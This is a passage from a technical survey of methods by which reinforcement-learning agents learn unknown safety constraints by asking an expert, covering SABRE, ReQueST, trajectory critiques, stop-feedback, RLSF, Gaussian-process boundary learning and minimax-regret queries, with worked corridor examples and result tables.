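plus the episodes that the learner needs to find its exploring policies. Those extra episodes can outnumber all the others. For the three learners that Bennett and colleagues consider, the total grows with 1/ε². One of these is UCB-VI, which works on MDPs with a finite number of states, and with it the total also grows with *H*⁸.

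The table shows how the terms containing *H* and ε change for a horizon of 5. Its values omit every other factor, so they are not forecasts.

| Allowed shortfall ε | Answers: *H*² ln(1/ε) | Episodes, minimum: *H*⁴/ε | Episodes with UCB-VI: *H*⁸/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58 | 6,250 | 39 million |
| 0.01 | 115 | 62,500 | 3.9 billion |
| 0.001 | 173 | 625,000 | 391 billion |

Making ε ten times smaller adds 58 to the first column but multiplies the second by 10 and the third by 100. The number of answers may actually grow somewhat faster, because one of the factors the theorem leaves out also grows with log(1/ε). Even so, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 would multiply the number of answers by at most about four.

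SABRE therefore saves the expert's time by using much more of the robot's. This tradeoff is worthwhile in a simulator or for a cheap robot that can practice overnight, but not for a machine that takes an hour to complete each episode.

### The SABRE experiment

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a simulated block MDP, where a small number of hidden states produce the agent's observations and each observation can come from only one of them. The simulation had 21 hidden states, 4 actions and a horizon of 5. The agent received a noisy, scrambled list of numbers instead of the hidden state, along with a list of safety measurements for each action. A weighted sum of these measurements determined whether the action was safe. The agent knew the form of this rule but not the weights.

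The agent could choose among four routes. One had high rewards, but the measurements there varied little, so the agent would learn the weights slowly. Another had negative rewards but let the agent learn the weights faster. The third was unsafe, and the fourth was safe but earned no reward.

For reinforcement learning, Bennett and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular method that works well in practice but lacks the kind of guarantee the theorem requires. SABRE spent the first 5,500 episodes exploring what was safe, the next 1,000 learning the task, and the last 500 following the resulting policy. For comparison, they ran ordinary PPO on the task reward for all 7,000 episodes with no safety rule. They ran each method five times.

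Both methods came close to the best possible return, 2.8. PPO took many unsafe actions along the way, and SABRE took none. The expert had to label only about 0.2% of the state-action pairs that the agent encountered.

The expert was a program that never made a mistake, and the hypothesis class contained the true rule, so the theory already guaranteed that SABRE would take no unsafe actions. The more informative result is how few labels and how little exploration it needed. It ran only one round per epoch, whereas the constants in the proof could require as many as 2,184 for a shortfall of 0.1 and 21 hidden states.

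The simpler agent that pursues its task from the beginning did almost as well as SABRE when it could ask for labels equally often, and it avoided the negative rewards that SABRE accumulated early on. SABRE learned the safety rule in fewer rounds of questions and reached a return of 1.9 after about 70 answers. This is a modest advantage in an environment built to reward an agent that explores safety first. Bennett and colleagues leave open whether the simpler agent has guarantees similar to SABRE's or fails badly in some environments.

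### Other ways to stay safe on the way

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) relaxes part of SABRE's setting by letting the agent ask a mentor for help while it is acting. The agent tries to follow the mentor's policy. This suits situations where doing nothing would be dangerous, but the mentor has to be available during the task.

*Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) removes the expert. Before taking an action, the agent looks for an abort trajectory, a plan that would get it back to safety afterwards. The paper tests this on balancing a pole on a moving cart and on navigating in two dimensions. This makes sense for physical hazards, where the danger is being unable to recover, but like a sensor, it wouldn't reveal a rule against entering a certain room.

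*ActSafe* (2024) is closer to SABRE because it also restricts exploration to a set of safe policies and picks the one that will encounter the most uncertainty. But that uncertainty is about the agent's model of its environment, whereas SABRE looks for uncertainty about the expert's rule.

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), a language model develops a set of safety rules over repeated episodes, using only a yes-or-no warning at each step. SABRE also uses yes-or-no answers, but here the warning is about a step the agent has just taken. The agent can discover a hazard by triggering it, which SABRE's setting forbids.

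### Asking about imagined behavior

An agent could avoid the journey altogether by showing the expert a realistic simulation of a place it hasn't visited. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method for this called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It works as follows:

1. Collect trajectories from the environment, and use them to train a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action.
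2. Use the model to compose hypothetical trajectories, and ask the expert to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
3. Train an ensemble of four neural networks to predict the labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the expert is satisfied with what the networks have learned.
5. Plan with the dynamics model and the predicted labels, and only then let the agent act.

In step 2, the program composes four kinds of trajectory. The first visits states where the networks' predictions differ most. The second has the highest predicted reward, which exposes bad behavior that the networks wrongly score as good. The third has the lowest predicted reward, to collect more examples of unsafe states. The fourth is as different as possible from the trajectories the expert has already labeled.

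The program measures disagreement about a step by calculating how far each network's predicted probabilities are from the ensemble's average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The mean of these four divergences equals the expected information gain described in the previous sections, with the four networks in place of the posterior.

A program that considered only disagreement might compose images that make no sense to the expert. ReQueST therefore chooses the trajectory with the highest value of

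usefulness + λ × log(probability of the trajectory under the learned model),

where usefulness is one of the four scores and λ sets the importance of realism. The best setting depends on the task. In a car-racing game, restricting the questions to trajectories that the dynamics model considered possible worked best. In a simple navigation task, the agent succeeded only without that restriction.

### Results with simulated experts

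The navigation task also tested safety. During training, the agent always started in one corner of a square. In the final test it started in the opposite corner, with a trap between it and the goal. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that asked only about trajectories the agent had taken. In one, the agent followed the policy that seemed best so far, and in the other it moved at random.

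When the test started in a different corner from training, ReQueST recognized every unsafe state in the test data without having visited any during training, and its agent never entered the trap. The other two methods rarely went near the trap, learned to recognize none of the unsafe states, and produced agents that failed 75% of the time. When the test started in the same corner as training, ReQueST had no such advantage.

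This is good evidence that asking about imagined states can reveal hazards that an agent would not encounter in its usual routine. But neither of the other methods deliberately sought out disputed states as SABRE does, so we can't conclude that imagining such states is better than travelling to them. Reddy and colleagues also gave the agent the correct rules of movement in this task instead of a learned dynamics model, and a program acted as the expert. Each question showed a single position, which could be anywhere on the map.

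In the navigation task, removing the questions about disagreement harmed performance, while removing any one of the other three kinds did not. The disagreement questions clustered around the edges of the trap and the goal, and the lowest-reward questions clustered inside the trap. In the car-racing game, the lowest-reward questions mattered most, because the car rarely left the road unless the program searched for ways to make it do so.

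ReQueST learns a penalty for unsafe states, not a hard constraint. In the navigation task, the agent lost 10 points for an unsafe step and gained 1 for a good one. In the car-racing game, it lost only 1 point for an unsafe step and gained 10 for a good one, so it could increase its score by cutting across the grass to reach a new stretch of road.

### Results with real people

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tried ReQueST with human contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). The agent had to collect up to three apples in a simulated 3D arena, using only the view from its own camera. In one version it could fall off the edge of the arena. In another it had to avoid touching two blocks that controlled its reward signal.

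Twenty contractors first explored the arenas for eight hours each, producing about 10 million frames to train the dynamics model. The model then generated short video clips of imagined behavior. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve rating how good or bad each moment was, with negative values near an edge or a block. Rating 700 clips took ten hours, so exploration accounted for about 94% of the human time.

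The first 500 clips showed random behavior. For the other 200, the program searched for behavior with the highest or lowest predicted reward. This experiment supports learning from imagined behavior, but it does not test whether disagreement is a good way to choose that behavior.

In the arena with the edge, training with ReQueST caused between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, which needed more than 900 falls even in the best case. All the falls during ReQueST's training happened because contractors made mistakes while exploring. The safer agent was less capable, eating two apples on average, compared with three for ordinary reinforcement learning and one for an agent that moved at random.

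Rahtz and colleagues then removed every trajectory that contained an unsafe state and repeated the process. The resulting agent was about as safe as before. The dynamics model's training data no longer included any falls, but the contractors could still mark the approach to the edge as bad. This works only if the agent passes through states that contractors can mark as bad before it reaches the unsafe one. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where there are almost no states between a safe grip and a broken cup.

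The kind of answer the expert gave also made a large difference. With the three labels from the original ReQueST, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten. The curves were more informative because they also showed whether the agent was getting closer to an apple.

### What the dynamics model has to get right

With SABRE, the expert judges something the agent saw, whereas with ReQueST the expert judges the dynamics model's prediction, which may be wrong. When the blocks were out of view in the first frame, the model that Rahtz and colleagues trained generated blocks in arbitrary places. They avoided the problem by starting the agent where it could see the blocks.

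The original method also collects its training data by letting the agent move at random, which can take it into unsafe states before it has asked any questions. Reddy and colleagues point out that the dynamics model can be reused for many later tasks, so this risk may be worth taking once. Safe demonstrations avoid most of the danger, as the 3D experiment showed, but people must then explore widely instead of just performing the task. That may be impractical for tasks like helicopter aerobatics, which few people can do safely.

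A good enough dynamics model would let the designer watch the finished agent in simulation before releasing it. Rahtz and colleagues could not do this because their 3D models did not stay coherent for a whole episode. Planning with the models was also slow. An episode of about 15 seconds took about 15 minutes to run on 50 machines in parallel.

*Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022) used ReQueST as a comparison and avoided the difficulty by giving it the true physics simulation instead of a learned model. Its ReQueST results therefore show how well the questions work when the pictures are accurate.

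In the flooded corridor, accurate pictures would make halving useful again. The robot could show the expert an imagined view of cell 4 and find the start of the flood with three questions, without leaving the start square. But suppose the flood starts at cell 3 and the model, which was not trained on images of the corridor, draws cell 4 with a dry floor. The expert correctly judges that the dry floor in the picture is safe. The robot concludes that cells 1 to 4 are allowed and drives into the water at cell 3. It could prevent this by asking again with a real photograph before entering each cell, but it would then need at least as many questions as a robot that had never used the model.

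## Asking about trajectories and asking for new demonstrations

Most of the questions so far have been about single states. An agent can also show the expert a whole trajectory and ask whether it breaks the constraint anywhere, or name two end points and ask for a new demonstration between them. One answer then covers many states, but the agent has to work out what it implies about each.

### What a label on a whole path reveals

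Under a hard constraint, a single forbidden state makes the whole trajectory unsafe. If the expert calls a trajectory safe, we therefore learn that every state on it is allowed, but if the expert calls it unsafe, we learn only that at least one state is forbidden. Pooled blood tests have the same imbalance, because a negative result clears everyone in the group but a positive one doesn't show who is infected.

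When hazards are rare, asking about a path can be more informative than asking about a single cell. Suppose the corridor has one hole (Family A), and the agent asks whether it is safe to drive from the start to cell 4 and back. Four of the eight hypotheses put the hole on this path, so the answer yields 1 bit, compared with 0.544 bits for a question about any one cell. If the path is safe, the agent next asks about driving to cell 6, and otherwise about driving to cell 2. The agent finds the hole with its third question, whereas it may need seven if it asks about single cells. In a corridor of 1,000 cells, ten questions about paths are enough to find the hole.

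This works because the path from the start to cell *k* is safe only if the hole is further on, so the agent can search for the hole the same way it would search for the edge of a flood. If the hazard is a flood (Family B), asking about the path to cell *k* gives the same answer as asking about cell *k* alone, so path questions have no advantage.

When hazards are common, paths make poor questions. Suppose nobody has walked the detour, and each cell is forbidden with a probability of one half, independently of the others. The path to cell 4 is safe only if all four cells are allowed, which has a probability of (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. The expected information gain is

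(1/16) × log₂ 16 + (15/16) × log₂(16/15) = 0.337 bits,

while a question about any single cell yields 1 bit. The answer "safe" would settle all four cells at once, but it comes only one time in 16. The other 15 times, the agent hears "unsafe", which raises the probability that each cell is forbidden only from 50% to 53.3%.

### How long the path should be

If the expert never errs, the information gain from a path is H(*P*), where *P* is the probability that every state on the path is allowed. This is highest when *P* is one half, so the agent should ask about a path with an even chance of being safe.

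If each state is forbidden independently with probability *q*, a path through *L* states is safe with probability (1 − *q*)^*L*. Setting this to one half gives

*L* = ln 2 / −ln(1 − *q*),

which is roughly 0.69/*q* when *q* is small.

| Chance that each state is forbidden | Best path length | Bits from one state | Bits from the best path | Bits from a 20-state path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.00002 |
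| 10% | 7 | 0.469 | 0.999 | 0.534 |
| 5% | 14 | 0.286 | 1.000 | 0.941 |
| 1% | 69 | 0.081 | 1.000 | 0.685 |

When states are not independent, the agent must calculate *P* from whole hypotheses. In the flooded corridor, multiplying the separate probabilities for the four cells would give the path to cell 4 a 20.5% chance of being safe instead of the correct 50%, and the agent would wrongly look for a shorter path.

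The rule suits paths that the expert can judge on a map or in a simulation. If the robot has to drive the path before asking about it, a 50% chance of a violation is unacceptable. Asking about a path that is 95% likely to be safe yields only 0.286 bits of information, and even a 5% risk may be too high.

### Letting the expert mark the bad parts

An expert who calls a path unsafe has usually noticed where it goes wrong and can say so with little extra effort. In the example with independent cells, asking about the path to cell 4 yields 0.337 bits if the expert answers only yes or no, and 1.875 bits if the expert also names the first forbidden cell.

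*Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (Cui and Niekum, 2018) goes further and lets the expert cut a trajectory into segments and label each one good or bad. The method, ARC, learns a reward function, so "good" means the actions in the segment are the best available. An expert could use the same kind of critique to mark segments as allowed or forbidden. If the corridor had a single hole, the expert would cut the path on either side of it, and one critique would label all eight cells.

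ARC chooses a trajectory in five steps:

1. Sample reward functions from the posterior by MCMC.
2. Find the best policy for each one, and use these policies to generate candidate trajectories.
3. For each action in a candidate, estimate how far a good or bad label would shift the posterior, and weight the two shifts by the probability of each label.
4. Add up these gains along the trajectory, assuming that every earlier action has received its expected label. Each further step counts for 10% less than the one before, because its estimate relies on more assumptions.
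5. Ask the expert to critique the candidate with the highest total.

The candidates come from complete policies because a program that picked the most informative action at each step might go back and forth in ways that people would find hard to judge.

Cui and Niekum tested ARC on 8×8 grids with between 8 and 48 features, using 100 grids for each number of features and a program as the expert. The expert needed only two cuts on average to label all eight actions in a trajectory. The comparison methods included one that asked about random trajectories and an earlier active method by Lopes, Melo and Montesano, which asked the expert to demonstrate the right action in the eight most uncertain states.

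In the grids with 48 features, ARC did much better than random trajectories after the same number of rounds, and it slowly caught up with the earlier active method. Catching up is a good result because learning the right action usually reveals more than learning that some action is wrong. ARC did better than both methods for the same amount of labeling effort. However, Cui and Niekum counted a cut, a label and a demonstrated action as equal effort, and they did not test this assumption with people.

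ARC also takes a lot of computation. It runs MCMC twice for every action in every candidate, and each step of each run requires solving a planning problem.

### Stopping the agent

A supervisor watching the agent can mark part of a trajectory as unsafe by stopping the agent there. But a careful supervisor acts before the agent reaches the hazard, so a stop in cell 3 may mean that the hazard is in cell 5.

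Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model this with the formula

*P*(stop) = 1 − exp(−α × *D*),

where *D* is the danger ahead. To calculate *D*, the program adds up the expected cost of the current step and every later one, multiplying by a number γ below 1 for each step of delay. A supervisor with a high γ looks further ahead. In a poster on the same work, Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback*, describe α as the supervisor's "worriedness".

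For example, suppose the agent is five steps from a hazard with a cost of 1, and α is 1. The probability that the supervisor stops it there is 28% if γ is 0.8, and 60% if γ is 0.98. The supervisor can also stop the agent at each later step, so with γ at 0.8, the probability of a stop by the time the agent enters the hazard is 97.5%.

The learner records where it was stopped and where it was allowed to continue, then uses MCMC to infer a penalty for each feature of the environment. Its next policy maximizes reward minus the estimated penalties rather than obeying a hard constraint.

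In a simulation with one goal and five hazards, the agent received ten pieces of feedback in each of 100 rounds. It then earned about five times as much reward as the best agent trained without feedback. According to the poster, a collision reset the environment, which probably accounts for part of this gain. The test was also favorable because the supervisor was a program that followed the formula the learner assumed.

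To check the formula against real behavior, Poletti and colleagues asked 100 volunteers to watch nine videos of an agent and say whether and when they would stop it. They plotted the comparison for four of the videos, using values of γ from 0.7 to 0.98. In three of the four, the volunteers' median stopping time was close to the formula's for at least one value of γ. This is a lenient test, since a learner would need to know the right value in advance. The volunteers also didn't train an agent, so the study doesn't show how well an agent would learn from them.

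### Spreading one label over many states

When the expert gives only one label for a long trajectory, the learner has to decide which states were unsafe. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents a method for this, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). It divides a trajectory into segments of equal length, or treats it as a single segment, and the expert labels a segment unsafe if any state in it is unsafe.

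RLSF copies each segment's label to every state in it and trains an ordinary classifier. With enough data, the classifier's estimate for a state approaches the share of its appearances that were in safe segments, and RLSF marks the state as forbidden if this share is below one half. An obvious alternative is to estimate a probability of safety for each state and multiply these to get the probability for the segment. But if each of 500 states starts at 50%, the product is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, and Chirra and colleagues found that training on such small numbers was unstable.

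If the expert never errs, a forbidden state never appears in a safe segment, so RLSF will correctly mark it as forbidden once it has enough data about it. But an allowed state may often appear in unsafe segments because of its neighbors. Suppose the hole is in cell 5, and a simulated robot drives the whole corridor on 20 trips and only as far as cell 3 on another 10. With an exact version space, one short trip would show that cells 1 to 3 are allowed. RLSF marks them as forbidden because they appear in safe segments only a third of the time. It also marks cells 4, 6, 7 and 8 as forbidden because they appear only in unsafe segments, which brings the total to seven false-forbidden errors.

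Such errors can be hard to correct, because an agent that avoids the cells won't collect the trips that would show they are safe. Chirra and colleagues suspect that this is why their agent became too cautious when they kept only its recent feedback. They also tried raising the permitted cost to offset the bias. This improved performance in one task, but too large an increase would remove the safety guarantee.

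Shorter segments reduce the bias, but the theory guarantees that it disappears only when each segment contains a single state. In the driving tasks, a new agent drove so badly that nearly every long segment would have been unsafe, and therefore uninformative. Chirra and colleagues therefore used single-state segments there and in tasks with small obstacles.

In the seven tasks with one label per trajectory, RLSF used between 647 and 4,170 labels on average. But in one obstacle task, it submitted 7,892 trajectories of 1,000 steps each and needed a label for every step, or nearly 7.9 million labels in total. A program supplied all of them, which no person could have done.

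### Choosing trajectories by novelty

RLSF asks about a trajectory if enough of its states are new, meaning that no earlier feedback covered them or very similar states. Chirra and colleagues chose this rule over looking for disagreement between hypotheses because training an ensemble takes a lot of computation and a single network's confidence is often unreliable. The rule also automatically reduces the number of questions as the agent runs out of new states to visit.

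In one comparison, the novelty rule produced about 1,950 queries, and the alternatives had a budget of 2,000. Novelty worked best, followed by choosing the trajectories the network was most uncertain about, and then random choice. The comparison averaged only three runs, but it suggests that novelty can be a useful substitute for disagreement when an agent keeps reaching unfamiliar places.

Novelty is a poor basis for choosing questions when familiar states are still ambiguous. If the expert has labeled a full crossing of the corridor unsafe, every cell has appeared in the feedback, so an agent that asks only about new states will never ask about a shorter path, even though all eight single-hole hypotheses still fit the feedback.

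### Assigning blame step by step

*TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) also learns from one label per trajectory, but it doesn't blame every step equally. Its model estimates the probability that the trajectory has been safe so far, and each step's score is the new probability divided by the previous one. If the probability stays at 95% after one step and falls to 38% after the next, those steps score 1 and 0.4, so the agent should avoid the second. Multiplying the scores gives the probability that the whole trajectory is safe, so the program can train them on a single label.

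In their setting, "unsafe" means that the total cost of the trajectory exceeded a limit, and the learner is given neither the costs nor the limit. A safe trajectory can include some costly steps, so the answer "safe" doesn't mean that every state in it is safe. Low and Kumar report that their method performed nearly as well as one given the true costs and limits. As with RLSF, a program supplied the labels.

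### Finding the boundary from a demonstration

A new demonstration, like the original detour, reveals what is forbidden only through the demonstrator's choices. In continuous space, the best evidence comes from places where the demonstration touches the boundary of the forbidden area. If the demonstrator takes the shortest permitted route, the path bends where it touches an obstacle, like a string pulled tight around it, and the direction of the bend shows which way the obstacle's surface faces.

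Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, apply this idea with a linear program. At each point of a demonstration, the program checks whether the cost and the known rules are enough to explain why no small change would improve the route. If they are not, the unknown constraint must be what prevents an improvement, so the point is on its boundary. The program then solves for the direction of the boundary and discards points where more than one direction would fit.

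The next step is to fit a Gaussian process to these points and directions. The constraint is an unknown function *g* of position, which is positive in forbidden places, zero on the boundary and negative or zero in allowed places. For each place, the Gaussian process gives a best estimate of *g*, the mean μ, and a standard deviation σ that measures the uncertainty of that estimate. The uncertainty is low near the known boundary points and rises with distance from them. The designer doesn't have to assume the obstacle is a box, although the method favors smooth shapes.

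A cautious planner can treat a place as safe only if μ + 2σ is zero or less. Chou and colleagues measured how much this rule reduces the planner's performance in two simulations, one with a tree-shaped obstacle and one with a car on hilly ground.

| Task and rule | False-safe errors | False-forbidden errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, using μ | 0.593% | 0.729% |
| Tree, using μ + 2σ | 0.004% | 31.4% |
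| Car, using μ | 1.741% | 0.424% |
| Car, using μ + 2σ | 0.071% | 64.8% |

The added caution removes nearly all the false-safe errors but puts much of the map off limits, mainly far from any demonstration. New demonstrations in those areas could remove this uncertainty, but only if they touch the boundary.

### Requesting a demonstration at an uncertain boundary

GP-ACL, a method by Qiu and colleagues, chooses start and goal points so that the demonstrator is likely to do this. They released it in December 2025 and published it at the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference in June 2026.

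Ideally, the agent would choose the demonstration whose boundary points have the greatest total uncertainty. But to predict where a demonstration will touch the boundary, it would need to know the constraint already. GP-ACL uses samples from the posterior instead:

1. Find the boundary points and directions in the existing demonstrations, and fit the Gaussian process.
2. Draw several functions from the posterior. Each one is a complete constraint hypothesis with its own boundary.
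3. On the boundary of each sampled function, find the point where the posterior variance is highest.
4. Choose start and goal points that should make the demonstrator press against the boundary there.
5. Ask for the demonstrations, add them to the data and repeat.

The third step is an optimization problem. For a sampled function ĝ, the program looks for the place *x* that maximizes

variance of *g*(*x*) given the data, subject to ĝ(*x*) = 0.

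Restricting the choice to the boundary matters because the most uncertain place overall may be deep inside an obstacle or far into open space, where no demonstration would touch the boundary.

For the fourth step, suppose the agent knows the eastern edge of a round pond but not the western edge, so the most uncertain boundary point is in the west. The program moves slightly into the pond from that point and draws a line through the new position, at right angles to the direction it moved. It follows the line both ways until it reaches places that are probably safe, and makes these the start and goal. The pond blocks the straight route between them, so the shortest permitted route has to bend around the western edge, which reveals where that edge is. In three dimensions there are many such lines, and the program picks the one along which the sampled obstacle extends furthest.

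This would not work if the boundary curved inward at that point, like the inside of a cup. In that case, the program looks for start and goal points along the line that runs straight into the boundary. The agent doesn't know the boundary's shape in advance, so it uses both constructions for every sample.

The start and goal must be safe according to the sampled function. In the first construction, each must also have at least a 55% chance of being safe according to the whole posterior. In the second, the threshold is 30% for the start and 55% for the goal. These thresholds are low, so some requests to a real demonstrator could begin or end in a forbidden place. The demonstrator would need to be able to refuse, and the agent could treat a refusal as evidence that the start or goal is forbidden.

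### How accurate GP-ACL was

Qiu and colleagues measured the advantage over random start and goal points by how often each method correctly classified randomly chosen places as allowed or forbidden.

| Simulated task | GP-ACL | Random end points |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first constraint | 0.9996 | 0.9788 |
| Unicycle, second constraint | 1.0 | 0.9912 |
| Unicycle, third constraint | 0.9956 | 0.9492 |
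| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 0.9919 | 0.9423 |
| Point mass in 3D | 0.9914 | 0.9724 |
| Point mass in 2D, rectangular obstacle | 0.9762 | 0.9692 |

For the first constraint on the unicycle, a model of a simple wheeled vehicle, GP-ACL misclassified one of the 2,500 places, compared with 53 for the random version. In the quadcopter task, GP-ACL's error rate was about a seventh of the random version's. Most of the improvement in the unicycle tasks came near the edges of obstacles, which is where GP-ACL directs its requests.

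GP-ACL had its lowest accuracy on the rectangle, and only a small advantage. Two known weaknesses may explain this. A shortest route that runs along a flat side reveals nothing about that side, and a Gaussian process tends to smooth out sharp corners, as Chou and colleagues saw with box-shaped obstacles.

Qiu and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the robot arm because its seven joints create a seven-dimensional space, which is hard to sample. They show the errors only in slices of that space.

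In the simulations, the demonstrations came from an optimizer that solved the same cost-minimization problem the learner assumed, so they came as close to the boundary as the theory requires. People tend to leave some space around an obstacle, and the learner could mistake that space for part of the obstacle. The simulated results are good evidence that the start and goal points were well chosen, but they don't show how accurate GP-ACL would be with human demonstrators.

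Qiu and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, GP-ACL is the first framework for active constraint inference in continuous state spaces. Whether this is true depends on what counts as constraint inference. They acknowledge earlier active methods and say GP-ACL differs partly because it doesn't need examples of unsafe behavior. SABRE, published in 2023, also asks an expert to resolve disagreements about an unknown safety rule, but it asks for labels instead of demonstrations.

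### What each kind of answer costs

Asking fewer questions helps only if each one doesn't take the expert much longer to answer. The table shows the average number of questions needed to find a single hole when the expert always answers correctly.

| Query | 8 cells | 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|
| One cell | 4.375 | 500.5 |
| A path from the start | 3 | 9.98 |
| A critique of the whole corridor | 1 | 1 |

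In the short corridor, asking the expert to judge paths instead of cells saves time only if a path takes less than about 1.5 times as long to judge as a cell. In the long corridor, it saves time even if a path takes 50 times as long. If a cell takes 5 seconds and a path takes 20, the agent would need 22 seconds of the expert's time with cells and 60 with paths in the short corridor. In the long one, it would need about 42 minutes with cells and just over 3 minutes with paths.

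If the expert has to inspect every state on a path separately, the agent should ask for a critique rather than a single label for the path. The single label follows from the labels of the individual states, so it can't contain more information than they do, and asking only for it wastes most of the expert's work. A single label makes more sense when the expert can judge the path as a whole, for instance by watching a short video.

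There is little evidence about how long real experts take. The contractors who rated 700 video clips for Rahtz and colleagues needed about 51 seconds per clip, but they drew a detailed curve for each one. A demonstration will often take longer than a label, and the demonstrator must be able to control the robot. Cui and Niekum point out that labels can come from someone who doesn't know the robot's controls, such as an employee at a remote call center. But a single demonstration can show the position and direction of the boundary at many points, which would take many yes-or-no labels to establish.

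## Asking only what changes the plan

To behave well, an agent only needs to know enough of the constraint to pick a good plan and be sure that the plan is allowed. Many disputed states are ones that no good plan would visit, so asking about them can remove a lot of uncertainty without changing what the agent does.

### Information and value

Suppose the owner installs a conveyor belt, known to be safe, beside the corridor. The robot loses five points by riding the belt from the start to the goal, compared with nine for driving through the corridor. If the hazard is a flood (Family B), the agent can still gain 1 bit by asking about cell 4, and three questions would locate the flood. But none of the answers would affect the trip, because the robot would lose fewer points on the belt even if the whole corridor were dry.

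A question's value is the average increase in reward that its answer makes possible, which differs from the amount of information the answer gives. For example, suppose the robot's task is to fetch the tool from cell 3. The trip is worth 8 points, and the robot will make it only if every remaining hypothesis allows cells 1 to 3.

| Cell the agent asks about | Expected information gain | Value of the answer |
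|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.544 bits | 0 |
| 2 | 0.811 bits | 0 |
| 3 | 0.954 bits | 5 |
| 4 | 1 bit | 4 |
| 5 | 0.954 bits | 3 |
| 6 | 0.811 bits | 2 |
| 7 | 0.544 bits | 1 |
| 8 | 0 bits | 0 |

The most valuable question is about cell 3, because either answer settles the plan. Asking about cell 4 is the most informative, but an agent that starts there has to ask again half the time, because cell 3 may still be allowed if cell 4 is forbidden.

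If the hazard is a single hole (Family A), every cell is equally informative, so an agent choosing questions by information gain has no reason to prefer the cells on its route. An agent that checks cells 1, 2 and 3 in turn, and stops if one is forbidden, needs an average of 2.625 questions to decide about the trip, compared with 4.375 to find the hole.

*Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lindner, 2023) makes the same point about learning rewards. Ordinary active learning tries to make a model accurate everywhere, but a reinforcement learning agent only needs a model good enough to find a good policy.

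### One chance to ask

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) applies this idea to a household robot that may interrupt its user only once. The robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route would dirty a carpet, and other routes would require moving boxes or opening a door. The user hasn't said which of these side effects are acceptable.

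The robot describes its surroundings with features, such as the position of each box and the cleanliness of each carpet. It sorts them into three groups:

- **Free:** the robot knows that it may change the feature.
- **Locked:** the robot knows that it must not.
- **Unknown:** the user has not said.

Each way of sorting the unknown features into free and locked is one constraint hypothesis. The robot treats unknown features as locked until the user answers, so it never enters a state where one of them differs from its starting value. The best policy under this rule is called safely optimal. Linear programming can find it but becomes impractical in very large environments.

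The first step is to discard features that could never matter. A feature is relevant if the robot's best policy would change it under at least one hypothesis. The program finds these features as follows:

1. Find the best policy if every unknown feature is free, and list the features it changes.
2. Lock some of the listed features, find the best policy again, and add any new features it changes.
3. Repeat for every combination of listed features, skipping combinations for which an earlier result already gives the best policy.
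4. Stop when no combinations are left.

In the switch example, the first policy crosses the carpet. When the program locks the carpet, it gets a policy that moves a box and opens a door, and further locking leads to a policy that involves a second box. The program finds these four features relevant and excludes a third box and another door because no best policy would touch them. It has to solve only 5 of the 16 planning problems that the four features could create.

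Next, the robot chooses *k* relevant features to ask about. Zhang and colleagues use minimax regret, which doesn't require a probability for each hypothesis. The regret of a query is the reward the robot loses because it did not ask a different query of the same size. Its maximum regret is

largest value of (reward after the other query − reward after this query),

where the search covers every other query and every hypothesis. The robot asks the query whose maximum regret is smallest.

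The following case uses the numbers from Zhang and colleagues' slides on the paper. A robot has four routes and can ask about two of three carpets.

| Route | Carpets it crosses | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −1 |
| C | 3 | −10 |
| D | None | −20 |

The next table compares the possible queries. The information and average reward columns assume that each carpet independently has a one-half probability of being free.

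| Query | Information | Average reward afterwards | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpets 1 and 2 | 2 bits | −10.25 | 10 |
| Carpets 1 and 3 | 2 bits | −8 | 1 |
| Carpets 2 and 3 | 2 bits | −15 | 20 |

All three queries are equally informative. If the robot asks about carpets 1 and 3, it loses at most 1 point, by taking route B when route A was also allowed. It can lose 10 points if it asks about carpets 1 and 2, which seems the natural choice because they lie on the best route. This happens when carpet 1 is locked and carpet 3 is free, because the robot has to take route D when it could have taken route C.

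Comparing every possible query would take too long when there are many features. The algorithm, MMRQ-k, starts with one query and finds the policy that produces its maximum regret. It adds every feature changed by that policy to a list of candidates, then evaluates the other queries it can build from the list. It skips any query that an earlier result proves to be no better. For example, starting with carpets 1 and 2 leads it to route C and therefore to carpet 3. Once the list stops growing and no queries are left to check, the best query found is the best overall.

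### How well the single query worked

Zhang and colleagues tested MMRQ-k on 1,500 random layouts of a 6×6 grid with ten carpets. Walking on carpet carried no penalty, and other cells carried a penalty of up to one point each. The robot always had one carpet-free route available.

MMRQ-k found a query with the smallest possible maximum regret in every case, as the theory requires. A greedy alternative, which starts with the features on the best route and adds more, was faster but often chose worse queries. The gap was widest when the robot could ask about four out of ten relevant carpets, which gives 210 possible queries. Choosing carefully made less difference when the robot could ask about only one or two carpets, or about nearly all of them.

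Minimax regret can give too much weight to unlikely cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured expected regret, assigning a probability that each feature was free. MMRQ-k still did better than the greedy method unless that probability was close to 0 or 1.

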